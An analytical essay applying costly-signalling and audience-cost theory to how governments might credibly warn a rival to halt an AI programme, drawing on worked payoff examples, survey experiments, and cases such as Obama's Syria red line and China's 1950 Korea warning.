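The numbers here are invented, but the order of moves follows Fearon's model, which the appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* sets out. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver decides whether to give way, and if the receiver does not, the sender decides whether to fight.

Suppose that two possible senders differ in how much they want the receiver to halt its AI programme. A halt is worth 100 to a resolved state, which thinks the programme could end its independence, and 40 to a bluffer, which mainly wants its own companies to catch up. Leaving war aside for now, assume that the receiver halts if it sees the signal and carries on otherwise. If the signal costs 50, the resolved state gains 50 by sending it and the bluffer would lose 10, so only the resolved state sends it. The same is true of any cost between 40 and 100.

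The gap narrows as a halt becomes worth more to the bluffer. If it were worth 90, the resolved state would have to give up more than 90 to distinguish itself from the bluffer, leaving it almost no net gain even if the signal worked.

Now suppose that a halt is worth 100 to both senders because they believe that the programme threatens their survival. They differ only in how much damage a war would do to them, which is 30 for the well-sheltered state and 70 for the exposed one. Each has an even chance of winning, and winning brings the halt. War is therefore worth 20 to the sheltered state (half of 100, less 30) and minus 20 to the exposed state. If the receiver carries on regardless, the sheltered state will fight and the exposed state will give in and get nothing.

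The receiver wants to know whether it faces the exposed state or the sheltered one, but it cannot find out from a sunk cost. If the signal is sure to produce a halt, the exposed state will accept a sunk cost of up to 100 to send it, because its alternative is worth nothing. The sheltered state will accept only up to 80, because it can always fight and expect 20. Any sunk cost that deters the exposed state therefore also deters the sheltered state, and a signal that cost 90 would come only from the state that was not going to fight. Making the signal less reliable does not help, since the exposed state still has more to gain each time it works.

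The textbook chapter *Military Mobilizations and Costly Signals* also argues that mobilising troops can reveal how resolved a state is, but is less useful for revealing what a war would cost that state or how well it would fight.

Reich (2025), in *Dynamic Screening*, builds a rival theory of crises on a similar idea. In Reich's model, two states incur small sunk costs as they wait each other out, and either can attack or concede at any time. A state that would do well in a war has little reason to keep bearing these costs to preserve peace, so it attacks early. A state that would do very badly concedes early because it fears an attack. The states that wait longest are only moderately resolved, and Reich concludes that governments will see a rival's investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. That seems too strong as a general rule, given how Khrushchev behaved in 1962. But the possibility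 is a problem for demonstrative signals, because a state that sends one would, by definition, rather not fight.

A penalty for backing down works differently, by making even the exposed state willing to fight. Suppose each state arranges to lose 30 if it threatens war and then gives in. The exposed state would then fight, because war is worth minus 20 to it and retreat is worth minus 30. The receiver still cannot tell the two states apart, but it no longer needs to, because either would fight. If the penalty were only 10, the exposed state would still retreat.

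Tying hands raises the risk of war. Suppose that the receiver carries on one time in ten, perhaps because it doubts that the penalty is real or cannot stop its own companies in time. The exposed state, which would have backed down every time without the penalty, now has a one in ten chance of a war that it would have preferred to avoid. It may still prefer this gamble to giving in, which is worth nothing, because a nine in ten chance of gaining 100 and a one in ten chance of losing 20 are worth 88 on average. Similarly, leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the risk of war is greater.

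If two governments both take superintelligence seriously, and each thinks that losing the race could mean losing its independence, nearly any government in the sender's position would make large sacrifices for a halt, including one that would never go to war over it. Such a sacrifice is then poor evidence of what the sender will do if the receiver ignores it.

Sunk costs are more useful at an earlier stage, when the receiver may doubt that the sender is worried at all. A government that regards AGI as an ordinary technology will not spend billions to stop it, so an expensive gesture could convince the receiver that the sender sees the programme as a threat to its survival. A demonstrative signal must also convey readiness to act, and for that the sender needs to change what it would later choose. It could accept a penalty for backing down or prepare for war. If the exposed state spends 25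 on shelters that cut its losses in a war from 70 to 40, fighting leaves it at minus 15 and giving in leaves it at minus 25, so it now fights.

### Military moves

Governments in a crisis usually move ships, aircraft or troops, and these moves are hard to classify. Fearon treated mobilisation as a sunk cost. Slantchev objects that states mobilise mainly to improve their chances of winning, and a state that is more likely to win has more reason to fight. A military move therefore sinks costs and ties hands at the same time. If the exposed state in the example above moves missile ships within range of the receiver's data centres and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, war becomes worth 10 to it (80 less 70) instead of minus 20. It would then fight even without any penalty for backing down.

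In Slantchev's model, one state holds territory that a challenger may want, and each chooses how far to mobilise. The defender does not know how much the challenger wants the territory. Challengers that want it only a little do not mobilise, and those that want it most mobilise enough to make the defender give up, so neither kind ends up at war. War can break out when the challenger is in between and mobilises enough to make attacking worthwhile for itself but not enough to make the defender give up. By the time fighting starts, neither side is mistaken about the other, but both have built up forces that make war their best remaining choice.

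A state sending a signal about AI could create the same trap. If it moves forces close enough to threaten the receiver's data centres, and the receiver strengthens its defences, both may become readier to fight. Quek argues that civil defence and similar preparations need not change either side's chance of winning, so they may show resolve with less risk of war. But some risk remains, since the shelters in the example made a state fight when it would otherwise have backed down, and a receiver might mistake a mass evacuation for the first step of an attack.

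Signalling also gives up surprise, which can lead resolved states to stay silent. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) describes resolved states that behave like unresolved ones because showing their resolve would probably lead the rival to prepare for war. They do this even in some cases where the rival would have complied if it had known. Surprise is valuable only to a state that would really attack, so losing it hurts that state more than a bluffer, whereas a costly signal needs to be harder for the bluffer to send. In an AI race, a receiver with some warning could guard its power supplies, copy its most valuable models to other sites or spread its computing over more data centres. A state planning a serious attack might therefore send no signal at all, so a receiver should not find silence too reassuring.

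### How people respond to costly signals

All of this assumes that the receiver reasons as the theory expects. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested that assumption with three experiments, two of them games played for money. In these games, one player (the sender) threatened to fight another (the receiver) over a prize. The computer secretly made each sender either a "true" type, which would always carry out the threat, or a "fake" type, which never would. The sender could make the threat for free or pay 2 points to make it. Quek set the payoffs so that a fake sender could never gain by paying, because the costly threat would earn at most 1 point and the free one at least 2. A receiver who worked this out would back away from a costly threat and confront a free one.

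The senders broadly behaved as the theory predicts. Online, 30 percent of true senders paid for the costly threat, compared with 11 percent of fake ones. Among 64 Massachusetts Institute of Technology students who played three rounds in a laboratory, the figures were 49 and 10 percent. But the cost of the threat hardly affected the receivers. Online, 55 percent backed away from a costly threat and 51 percent from a free one. In the laboratory, the figures were 71 and 56 percent, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group.

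Receivers in Quek's online game lost money by ignoring whether a threat was costly. In the pool of threats he used, three-quarters of the costly ones came from true senders and two-thirds of the free ones came from fakes. Backing away always earned 6 points, while confronting would have earned an average of 4 against a costly threat and about 7.3 against a free one. Receivers would have done better on average by backing away from costly threats and confronting free ones.

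The games also suggest that a missing signal is weak evidence that a sender will not fight. Even in the laboratory, about half of the senders who were certain to fight did not pay to signal.

Politicians may read signals better than players in an online game do. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and on the public. Both sinking costs and tying hands affected how resolved a state seemed to each group. But the politicians differed a good deal in how much they believed a signal, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. The same act might therefore alarm one president but not the next, and a sender could not predict which from their careers.

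The Knesset survey asked people what they believed, while Quek's games required them to act on it, which could explain part of the disagreement. The size of the cost probably explains some of it too. In the later paper on the four mechanisms, Quek gave 1,707 American adults a story in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Each person read about one mechanism and one level of cost, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 for "very unlikely" to 6 for "very likely". These were the average ratings:

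| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four mechanisms, a small cost was no better than none. A large sunk cost and a large penalty for backing down both made the threat more believable. A large installment cost may not have, since its advantage over a free threat could have been due to chance. Only the reducible cost helped at both levels. The money games had used a cost of 2, so receivers there may have ignored the signal because it looked small, even though it was enough to deter any sensible bluffer. If so, a sender that chooses the smallest cost that would deter a bluffer may not convince anyone.

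Comparisons between the rows need some caution because the four free threats were logically identical, yet their ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45, so wording alone shifted ratings by more than a point. Reducible costs show the steepest rise partly because they start from the lowest rating, and at the highest cost they are level with tied hands. This is unsurprising because Quek's version refunded the whole cost, so with either signal X could fight and lose nothing or back down and lose 10. The two signals differ only if Z withdraws, in which case X loses the prepaid cost but never incurs the tied-hands penalty.

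### Paying once or continuing to pay

A demonstrative signal happens on a particular day, which makes it easy to notice but also means the sender has to get it right the first time. The sender must guess how large the act should be, and Quek's ratings suggest that guessing too low gains it nothing. Alfred Vagts, a historian whom Schelling cites, thought a demonstration that falls short could leave the sender worse off, because it suggests the opposite of stern intent.

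Repeating an ignored signal does not help. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, so a state that sends a costly signal and is ignored goes on to fight. If the state sends a second signal instead, the receiver sees that it did not fight after the first.

Words are more useful for correcting a misreading than for showing resolve. If the receiver mistakes the destruction of its chips for protectionism, the sender can explain its motive through the incident channel. Yoder argues that a state making a threat has good reason to be honest about which issue it cares about, because that is where it wants concessions. The receiver could therefore believe that the act was about AI and still doubt how far the sender would go.

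An ongoing cost avoids some of these difficulties. The sender can raise it if the receiver does not respond. The receiver also sees the sender choose each month to keep bearing it, so the receiver's information stays up to date. This matters most after a change of government, when a single costly act by the last leader is weak evidence about the new one.

Quek's survey seems to point the other way. At the highest cost level, installment costs did worse than every other type except sunk costs, and their effect was the least certain. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, especially ones the sender might never pay. But respondents were judging a plan to pay, before the sender had paid anything. The argument for continuing costs depends on payments the receiver has already seen, which the survey did not test. The more serious objection is that such evidence takes time to build up,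 and a sender might not have that time if a rival's AI research could run away within a few months.

Kennedy's blockade of Cuba combined the two. It began with a public announcement that nobody could miss, and it created costs and risks that would last as long as the ships stayed. Kennedy warned Americans to expect "many months of sacrifice". The announcement also made it harder for him to retreat. Even so, Soviet sources suggest the blockade did not immediately convince Khrushchev to back down, and it was only one of several American moves.

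A sender in an AI race has a further reason to care about time, because it is usually the state falling behind. Yoder points out that a rising state's threats become more believable as its power grows, because it will be more willing to fight. The reverse should hold for a declining state. Suppose that after a year of AI progress, the sheltered state's chance of winning has dropped from 50 to 20 percent. War is now worth minus 10 to it, so it would give in, however much it spent on a signal the year before. If it had also accepted a penalty of 30 for backing down, it would still fight. The exposed state would back down, because war would now be worth minus 50 to it, a greater loss than the penalty.

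## Public warnings and the price of backing down

A penalty for backing down can keep a threat believable even as the sender grows weaker, but someone must impose it, and in Fearon's best-known account that is the leader's own public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers this public penalty, called audience costs, which grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts.

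The exposed state in the worked example valued war at minus 20 and giving in at 0. Suppose that each week of public confrontation lowers the value of giving in by 5. For the first three weeks the state would rather give in than fight, but by the fifth week giving in would be worth minus 25, so it would fight. A state that would never fight does best to give in early, when it loses least by doing so. Each week that the sender stays in therefore gives the receiver a little more evidence that the sender is willing to fight.

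Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more clearly than other states. For this to work, the public must notice the threat and punish a leader who abandons it, and both the leader and the rival must expect that punishment. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, adds that making the threat must not raise the opponent's own cost of giving way. He also notes that Fearon's model assumes the punishment without explaining it, and that the advantage for democracies is a hypothesis added to the model from outside.

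### What voters notice and punish

Voters can hold a leader to a threat only if they know what the leader threatened. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) cites an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences". A leader who was that vague can later say that the warning did not cover the rival's action, or that a lesser response has already fulfilled it.

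People do seem to mind a retreat when the threat is clear. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published survey experiments in which Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to send troops and then stayed out than when the president stayed out from the start. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that Tomz found greater disapproval of a retreat once fighting had begun, but no evidence that a president could increase it beforehand, for instance with a show of force. This fits Fearon's model less well, because without such an increase the weekly 5 points in the example would not build up. Trager and Vavreck's own evidence supports the theory more, and suggests that the public penalty can be large enough for a president to prefer a losing war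 to a retreat.

Tomz's second president, unlike the first, both broke a promise and threatened a war that some voters never wanted. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, ran an experiment to separate voters' reactions to each and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Part of what looked like punishment for retreating was punishment for making the threat at all, which they call a *belligerence cost*. The balance between the two depends on who supports the leader.

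A belligerence cost does not commit a leader to carrying out a threat. Voters who dislike the threat will disapprove of the leader whether or not the leader follows through, so the cost is sunk. If those voters dislike war even more than threats, the leader also has a reason to back down.

Other research suggests that voters mainly judge competence. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) found that voters punish leaders who back down more for seeming incompetent than for damaging the nation's reputation. One of the researchers summarises the work in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019). If so, a leader with a good explanation can back down with little punishment. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. A leader who had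 issued a warning about AI would usually have new information to point to, since estimates of a rival's programme would change all the time.

Surveys tell people directly that a leader broke a promise, which news coverage may not do. Snyder and Borghard therefore searched the crises since 1945 for a case in which the public opposed military action, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear case. The Suez crisis of 1956 should be easy for the theory to explain, because Britain and France issued an ultimatum to Egypt, sent troops and then withdrew. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public did not punish the retreat. When voters did punish a leader, they had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

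Some defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who fear them never make threats they might have to abandon. This is a fair point about statistics on past crises, but it does not explain everything, since leaders sometimes do abandon threats and the consequences can then be observed. The surveys probably reflect a real dislike of empty threats that is seldom strong enough to decide what a government does.

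### Leaders who keep an exit open

Reiter argues that leaders almost never make public threats to tie their own hands, which they would do often if they believed such threats bound them and wanted to be bound. A leader who gives up the freedom to back down may end up in the wrong war, and with nuclear weapons involved, most leaders find that risk too great. On Reiter's account, every alliance treaty signed since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that a member can stay out of a war without breaking it. Leaders occasionally add a firmer public statement, but they bind themselves as little as they can.

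Reiter finds that leaders prefer to sink costs because doing so leaves them free to avoid a war. That freedom weakens a demonstrative signal, since the receiver can also see that the leader is still free to back down.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar view in 2012 by studying great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders avoid public commitments, that opponents ignore the commitments they do make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev replies that the first two claims are hard to reconcile. If public commitments bind leaders, opponents have good reason to heed them, and if commitments aren't binding, leaders have no reason to avoid them.

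Slantchev's reply is logically persuasive, and some of Trachtenberg's own cases support it. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign minister, Kiderlen, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage at home when it had to settle for less. During the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence and could then hardly make even minor concessions. But Snyder and Borghard think he already had little room to concede, because the British public and much of the cabinet were furious with France before he published anything.

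A public AI warning with no loopholes would be unusual, so a receiver that knew this history might take it more seriously. The receiver would also read the text closely to check for loopholes.

### What the rival understands

The rival must work out what the sender's public thinks, whether that public would punish a retreat, and whether the leader fears that punishment. Snyder and Borghard doubt that many governments do this. People tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character rather than by the pressures on its leader.

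The historical record on public warnings is thin and disputed. During the Eastern Crisis of 1878, when Britain threatened Russia over its gains from the Ottoman Empire, the Russian ambassador in London, Shuvalov, advised his government not to be provoked by warlike British statements. Trachtenberg takes this as evidence that British public threats made no difference. Slantchev replies that an ambassador's advice does not show what the government thought, and that Shuvalov's career was ruined after Russia gave way. Slantchev also objects that Trachtenberg dismisses the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's concern about American audience costs in 1962.

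Ordinary people seem to judge a country's resolve partly by whether they like it. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, asked 13,051 people in 11 countries near China how China would behave in a crisis with their own country. People who thought China was stronger also thought it more resolved, as deterrence theory would predict, but negative feelings about China predicted higher estimates of its resolve about as well as perceived strength did. If officials react the same way, those who already dislike the sender would be the readiest to believe its warning, and they are also the least inclined to compromise with it.

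### Audiences in China

Much of this evidence comes from democracies, but an AI warning might well come from China, which has no elections in which voters could punish a leader for backing down. The theory might therefore seem to be of no use to Beijing.

*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) shows that public warnings from many autocracies can be credible too. Most authoritarian leaders depend on a group of senior officials or officers who can remove them. The risk of removal can make a leader's warnings credible if members of the group can talk to each other without the leader finding out and punishing them, if their own careers would survive the leader's fall, and if foreigners can see that removal is possible. The Soviet Union after Stalin met these conditions well enough for party leaders to oust Khrushchev in 1964, with help from the secret police, which he did not control. In Weeks's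 statistical tests, democracies had no significant signalling advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The main exceptions were regimes built around one person, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

China after Mao, with its collective leadership and regular handovers, looked much like the Soviet case. But Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022 with allies in the top posts, which has probably moved China towards Weeks's exceptions. Even if senior officials could still punish Xi for a humiliating retreat, few people in Washington could tell, and the theory requires Washington to know.

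The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Chinese leaders can also signal resolve by allowing nationalist protests, because a crowd is hard to disperse and may turn against the government. The authorities allowed large protests after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They prevented protests after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, which made a settlement easier. The method depends on a grievance that people feel strongly, and an American laboratory's automated research programme is unlikely to provoke as much anger as the embassy bombing did.

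Chinese leaders also have ways to calm the public. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in China that tested how leaders might win acceptance for a retreat in a hypothetical crisis with Japan. The results suggest that leaders could pledge economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country, accept United Nations mediation or point out what a war would cost. The easier it is for a leader to back down in these ways, the less a public threat commits that leader.

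According to NBR's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, none of China's crises has turned into warfare since its 1988 clash with Vietnam in the Spratly Islands, partly because Beijing tends to stop pushing when it meets strong resistance. Before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the U.S. House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Chinese officials warned for months of dire consequences, and an editor at a state-run tabloid raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. Pelosi landed safely, and China then held unprecedented exercises around the island and fired ballistic missiles into the sea. Chubb and colleagues note that some foreign observers saw China's response as proof of resolve, while others concluded that Beijing had not carried out its threat.

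Given this history, an American president could discount a public Chinese warning about AI. That might be a serious mistake, because a state that backs down over a reef may still stand firm when its survival is at stake. But China would need something besides its public's anger to show that it was more serious this time.

### The red line in Syria

The most familiar recent case of a public threshold is President Barack Obama's red line in Syria's civil war. Answering a reporter on 20 August 2012, he said the line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus, but not what the United States would do.

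By June 2013 the US government had concluded that the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale. It promised more support to the rebels but did not attack. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held suburban area outside Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, while other counts were much lower.

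American warships carrying cruise missiles were within range. But on 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part in a strike, and two days later Obama announced that he had decided to attack but would first ask Congress for approval. Congress looked likely to refuse. A Gallup poll in early September found 51 percent of Americans against military action and 36 percent in favour.

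On 9 September 2013 a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad was not about to do it. Russia took up the idea the same day and Syria accepted it. By 14 September Washington and Moscow had agreed on a timetable, and Obama never launched the strike. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014.

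Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Within three days President Donald Trump, who had publicly urged Obama not to attack Syria in 2013, ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the airbase from which Washington said the attack had been launched. American officers warned their Russian counterparts beforehand. A year later, after another chemical attack at Douma, the United States, Britain and France launched a larger strike.

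Obama's critics see a failure of credibility. He named a line, Assad crossed it and the United States did not strike, so every other government had reason to discount the next American warning. They can also point out that chemical attacks continued. Obama's defenders see successful coercion, because the threat of force removed far more chemical weapons than bombing could have. A strike on the stockpile itself might have released the chemicals.

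Each side is judging a different threat. Obama's statement of August 2012 was meant to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, and it failed. His threat of August 2013, with ships in position, helped produce a large concession he had not demanded, though it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. Assad and his Russian backers gave way when Congress seemed about to reject an attack, which suggests that even a modest chance of one worried them, or that they did not value the weapons much.

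Syria counts against Fearon's theory of audience costs. Obama's warning was famous and the violation was flagrant, yet most Americans with an opinion preferred that he not carry out the threat. Much of the anger at the retreat came from foreign-policy specialists and allied governments. Trump's strike does not support the theory either, because it enforced a line that Obama had drawn and that Trump had opposed enforcing.

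### Warning a rival about AI in public

The Ghouta attack left victims and contaminated soil, and United Nations inspectors confirmed within four weeks that the weapon was sarin. Voters would have no comparable evidence that a company had handed its research over to AI. If a president had declared this intolerable, most people would not know it had happened unless the government published its intelligence, and a government that wanted to back down could keep quiet or say the evidence was unclear. Even in Syria, Obama's threshold of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons left room to ignore smaller attacks.

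A sender could make up for some of this by involving people who do follow the subject. Kenneth Schultz, whose work Snyder and Borghard discuss, found that a democracy's threats tend to succeed when the opposition party agrees with the policy. If both American parties endorsed a warning about a rival's AI in advance, in a resolution naming the evidence that would count, it would be more convincing than a presidential speech. The failure to win over Congress in 2013 shows the risk of asking for support after issuing the threat.

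Slantchev's extra condition is the larger difficulty, because a public warning also gives the receiver an audience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the receiver would lose 40 by halting its programme and 100 in a war. It should halt if it thinks the chance of war is otherwise above 40 percent. If the sender makes the demand in public, the receiver's leader will also look weak for obeying it, which might raise the loss from halting to 70. The receiver would then halt only if it thought the chance of war was above 70 percent. Unless going public raises the receiver's estimate by more than 30 percentage points, the sender would do better to deliver the same message privately.

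There is some evidence that public threats can make a crisis harder to end. Quek and Johnston found that American military threats may make the Chinese public more hostile and keep a crisis from winding down. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts, mostly in the Indo-Pacific, about a crisis involving a public threat from Beijing, online outrage and street demonstrations. The experts became more convinced that China would use force and would not back down. But the main effect on the policies they favoured was provocation, which worked against Beijing's interests by making the experts less willing to give way.

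An American president who received such a warning would find it particularly hard to yield in public. Halting the programme would mean ordering private companies to stop their most valuable work because a foreign rival had demanded it. The companies would fight the order, and opponents in both parties could call it surrender. A Chinese leader would face less open criticism but has staked much authority on national strength and on not bowing to foreign pressure.

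Companies and investors would also hear a public warning, though the standard theory gives them little attention. Suppose Beijing warned that it would not tolerate automated AI research and implied that data centres might be targets. Shares in the companies that own them might fall within minutes. Insurers and lenders would ask what the threat meant, and the companies would ask Washington for protection. This reaction would make the warning hard to miss. It might push Washington towards a settlement, or towards defending the data centres, which would alarm Beijing. If share prices barely moved, US officials might conclude that nobody believed the threat.

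A sender that does go public can limit the harm by asking for something the receiver could plausibly have chosen for itself. Kerry's remark worked partly because Russia could present the disarmament of Syria as its own proposal. Similarly, a laboratory could pause a training run and call it a safety decision, or both governments could accept the same inspection. The sender's leader would then have no visible victory, which may be hard to explain at home after weeks of rousing the public against the rival's AI.

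## Warnings that were missed or disbelieved

A private warning lets the receiver's leader back down out of public view, but few people see it, and any of them can lose it, soften it or dismiss it as a bluff. This risk remains even when the signal is costly to send. In Quek's games, senders understood the value of a costly threat better than receivers did. A real government also has to notice the threat among hundreds of other reports, work out what it refers to and decide whether to trust the messenger.

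In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis divided the evidence governments use into *signals* and *indices*. A signal in his narrow sense is a statement or act whose meaning both sides already share, such as a formal protest, the recall of an ambassador, or a foreign minister's promise to fight. A state can send one as easily when it is lying as when it is honest. An index is evidence that the receiver thinks the sender could not easily fake because it is tied to the sender's capabilities or intentions, such as trains carrying ammunition to the border.

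Receivers give indices more weight than ordinary messages, but only while they believe that nobody staged them. A costly signal falls between the two, since the sender produces it on purpose but a bluffer would lose a lot by copying it. A state with a serious warning therefore has to make its rival see that it is sending a message, and also let the rival find evidence that does not look staged.

### China's warning through India, 1950

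North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By late September American-led United Nations forces had driven its army back towards the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas. On 27 September President Truman authorised their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, to pursue the North Korean army across the parallel.

Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, responded in a speech a few days later. *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950), a report in Hong Kong's China Mail, said Zhou promised that China would not "stand idle" if imperialists invaded its neighbour. On the night of 2 October, Zhou called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, because the United States had no embassy in Beijing. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not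 sit by and would *guan*. The Wilson Center's English summary translates this verb as "take charge", but it can mean anything from taking an interest to taking over. Panikkar pointed out that American troops might cross within 12 hours, while the Indian government would need 18 hours after receiving the telegram to do anything useful. Zhou answered that this was the Americans' business.

The warning that reached Washington was more explicit than the published Chinese transcript, and it made clear how the US could avoid Chinese intervention. In *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, Webb (1950) told American embassies that China would send troops into North Korea if US forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The transcript doesn't mention sending troops or explicitly exempt South Korean forces. Panikkar may have filled the gaps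 from other conversations, or the transcript may leave something out.

Senior officials still discounted China's warning. Even before Zhou spoke to Panikkar, Alan Kirk, the American ambassador in Moscow, had seen similar Indian reports and decided that China was probably bluffing. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950), he reasoned that the logical time to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces held only a corner of the peninsula and a large Chinese army could have defeated them. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007), a study based almost entirely on American records, describes a CIA memorandum of 2 October that dismissed the Indian warnings on the grounds that India was biased against American policy in Korea.

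There was some reason to be cautious about Panikkar. According to the Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal*, Zhou had also assured the ambassador that China had no immediate plans in Tibet, which Chinese troops entered that October. But distrust of Panikkar does not fully explain the disbelief, because Kirk had also heard of a similar report from the Dutch chargé in Beijing and found that hard to accept too.

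Ovodenko puts more weight on what American officials assumed about Moscow. Most of them saw communist China as a Soviet satellite, so they thought it would intervene only with Soviet approval, and that the Soviet Union would approve only if it was ready to risk a world war. Because Moscow was plainly being careful, and barely protested when American aircraft attacked a Soviet airfield, they concluded that China would stay out. In Jervis's terms, Soviet caution was an index that was hard to fake, but it was evidence of Moscow's intentions rather than Beijing's. In *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950), Mao reported on 13 October that Chinese leaders had agreed to send troops even without Soviet air support.

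A few people in the State Department came closer to heeding Zhou's threat. Its Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Northeast Asia, thought it probably was a bluff but proposed sending only South Korean troops north, which would have met China's condition as Washington understood it. Others thought hesitating was the real danger. Henderson (1950), the ambassador in Delhi, argued in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* that wavering in the face of Chinese threats might encourage China to intervene. Anyone who reasons this way will treat a warning as a reason to press on.

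A visible army might have outweighed these arguments, but China hid its army. Ovodenko cites intelligence reports that the authorities were clearing civilians from the Manchurian side of the border to conceal military activity, and that soldiers were crossing at night disguised as civilians before changing into North Korean uniforms. China was preparing to fight and valued surprise more than being believed. American intelligence still estimated that China had 210,000 troops in Manchuria in early September. This should have been a strong index, but the consul general in Hong Kong, James Wilkinson, thought that any troops there had been "planted for U.S. consumption".

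China issued its warning before its leaders had decided to intervene, so even a spy among them might not have learned whether they would. A summary on commonprogram.science of a leadership meeting on 4 October 1950 records that most of those present thought sending troops too risky, although Mao said that it would be shameful to stand by. Some historians, notably Chen Jian, think that Mao leaned towards intervention for reasons that went well beyond the 38th parallel. If so, an American halt there might not have kept China out, and the case is a less clear example of a good warning that went unheeded.

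American troops crossed into North Korea in the second week of October, and Beijing repeated its warning. Wilkinson (1950), in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State*, reported a flurry in the gold market but no change in the general opinion that China would stay out. On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that China could get at most 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, the border river, and that they would be "slaughtered". Within four days Chinese divisions were crossing, part of a force of more than 300,000. The US Army's chief of staff, General Collins, still thought the first reported crossings might be a face-saving gesture, according to the US Army history reproduced on *Korean Service*. On 25 November China launched a massive offensive.

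Zhou's next warning, about Indochina, was harder to dismiss. In a telegram from London, Penfield (1951) reported that British officials were inclined to treat it as propaganda but felt uneasy that Zhou "may really mean what he says". Beijing later weakened the effect of its warnings by issuing 497 "serious warnings" to the United States between 1958 and the end of 1971, mostly over military flights, and doing little to follow them up.

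A state that wants to warn a rival about AI should not rely on a go-between, even a well-meaning one. In September 1950 Washington had used Panikkar to advise Beijing to stay out of Korea. An earlier telegram from Henderson records an agreement that the advice would work better if India presented it as its own opinion. Such messages are convenient for the sender, but they make it hard to tell whose views a go-between is expressing. A Chinese warning that reached the White House only through a visiting scientist or the head of an American chip company would be as easy to dismiss as Panikkar's. Beijing would do better to deliver the warning through the official channel and have someone else, with separate access to the White House, confirm that it came from China's leaders.

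### A nuclear alert without an explanation, 1969

In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. For more than two weeks, bomber crews cut back on training flights so that more aircraft were ready to launch, and the navy watched Soviet ships more closely. Near the end, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over the far north. Nixon's staff wanted steps that Soviet intelligence would notice but the American public would not.

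Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, argue that Nixon used the alert to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. He called this his "madman theory". The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball see the alert as a substitute for a large attack on North Vietnam that Nixon had threatened for early November and then dropped.

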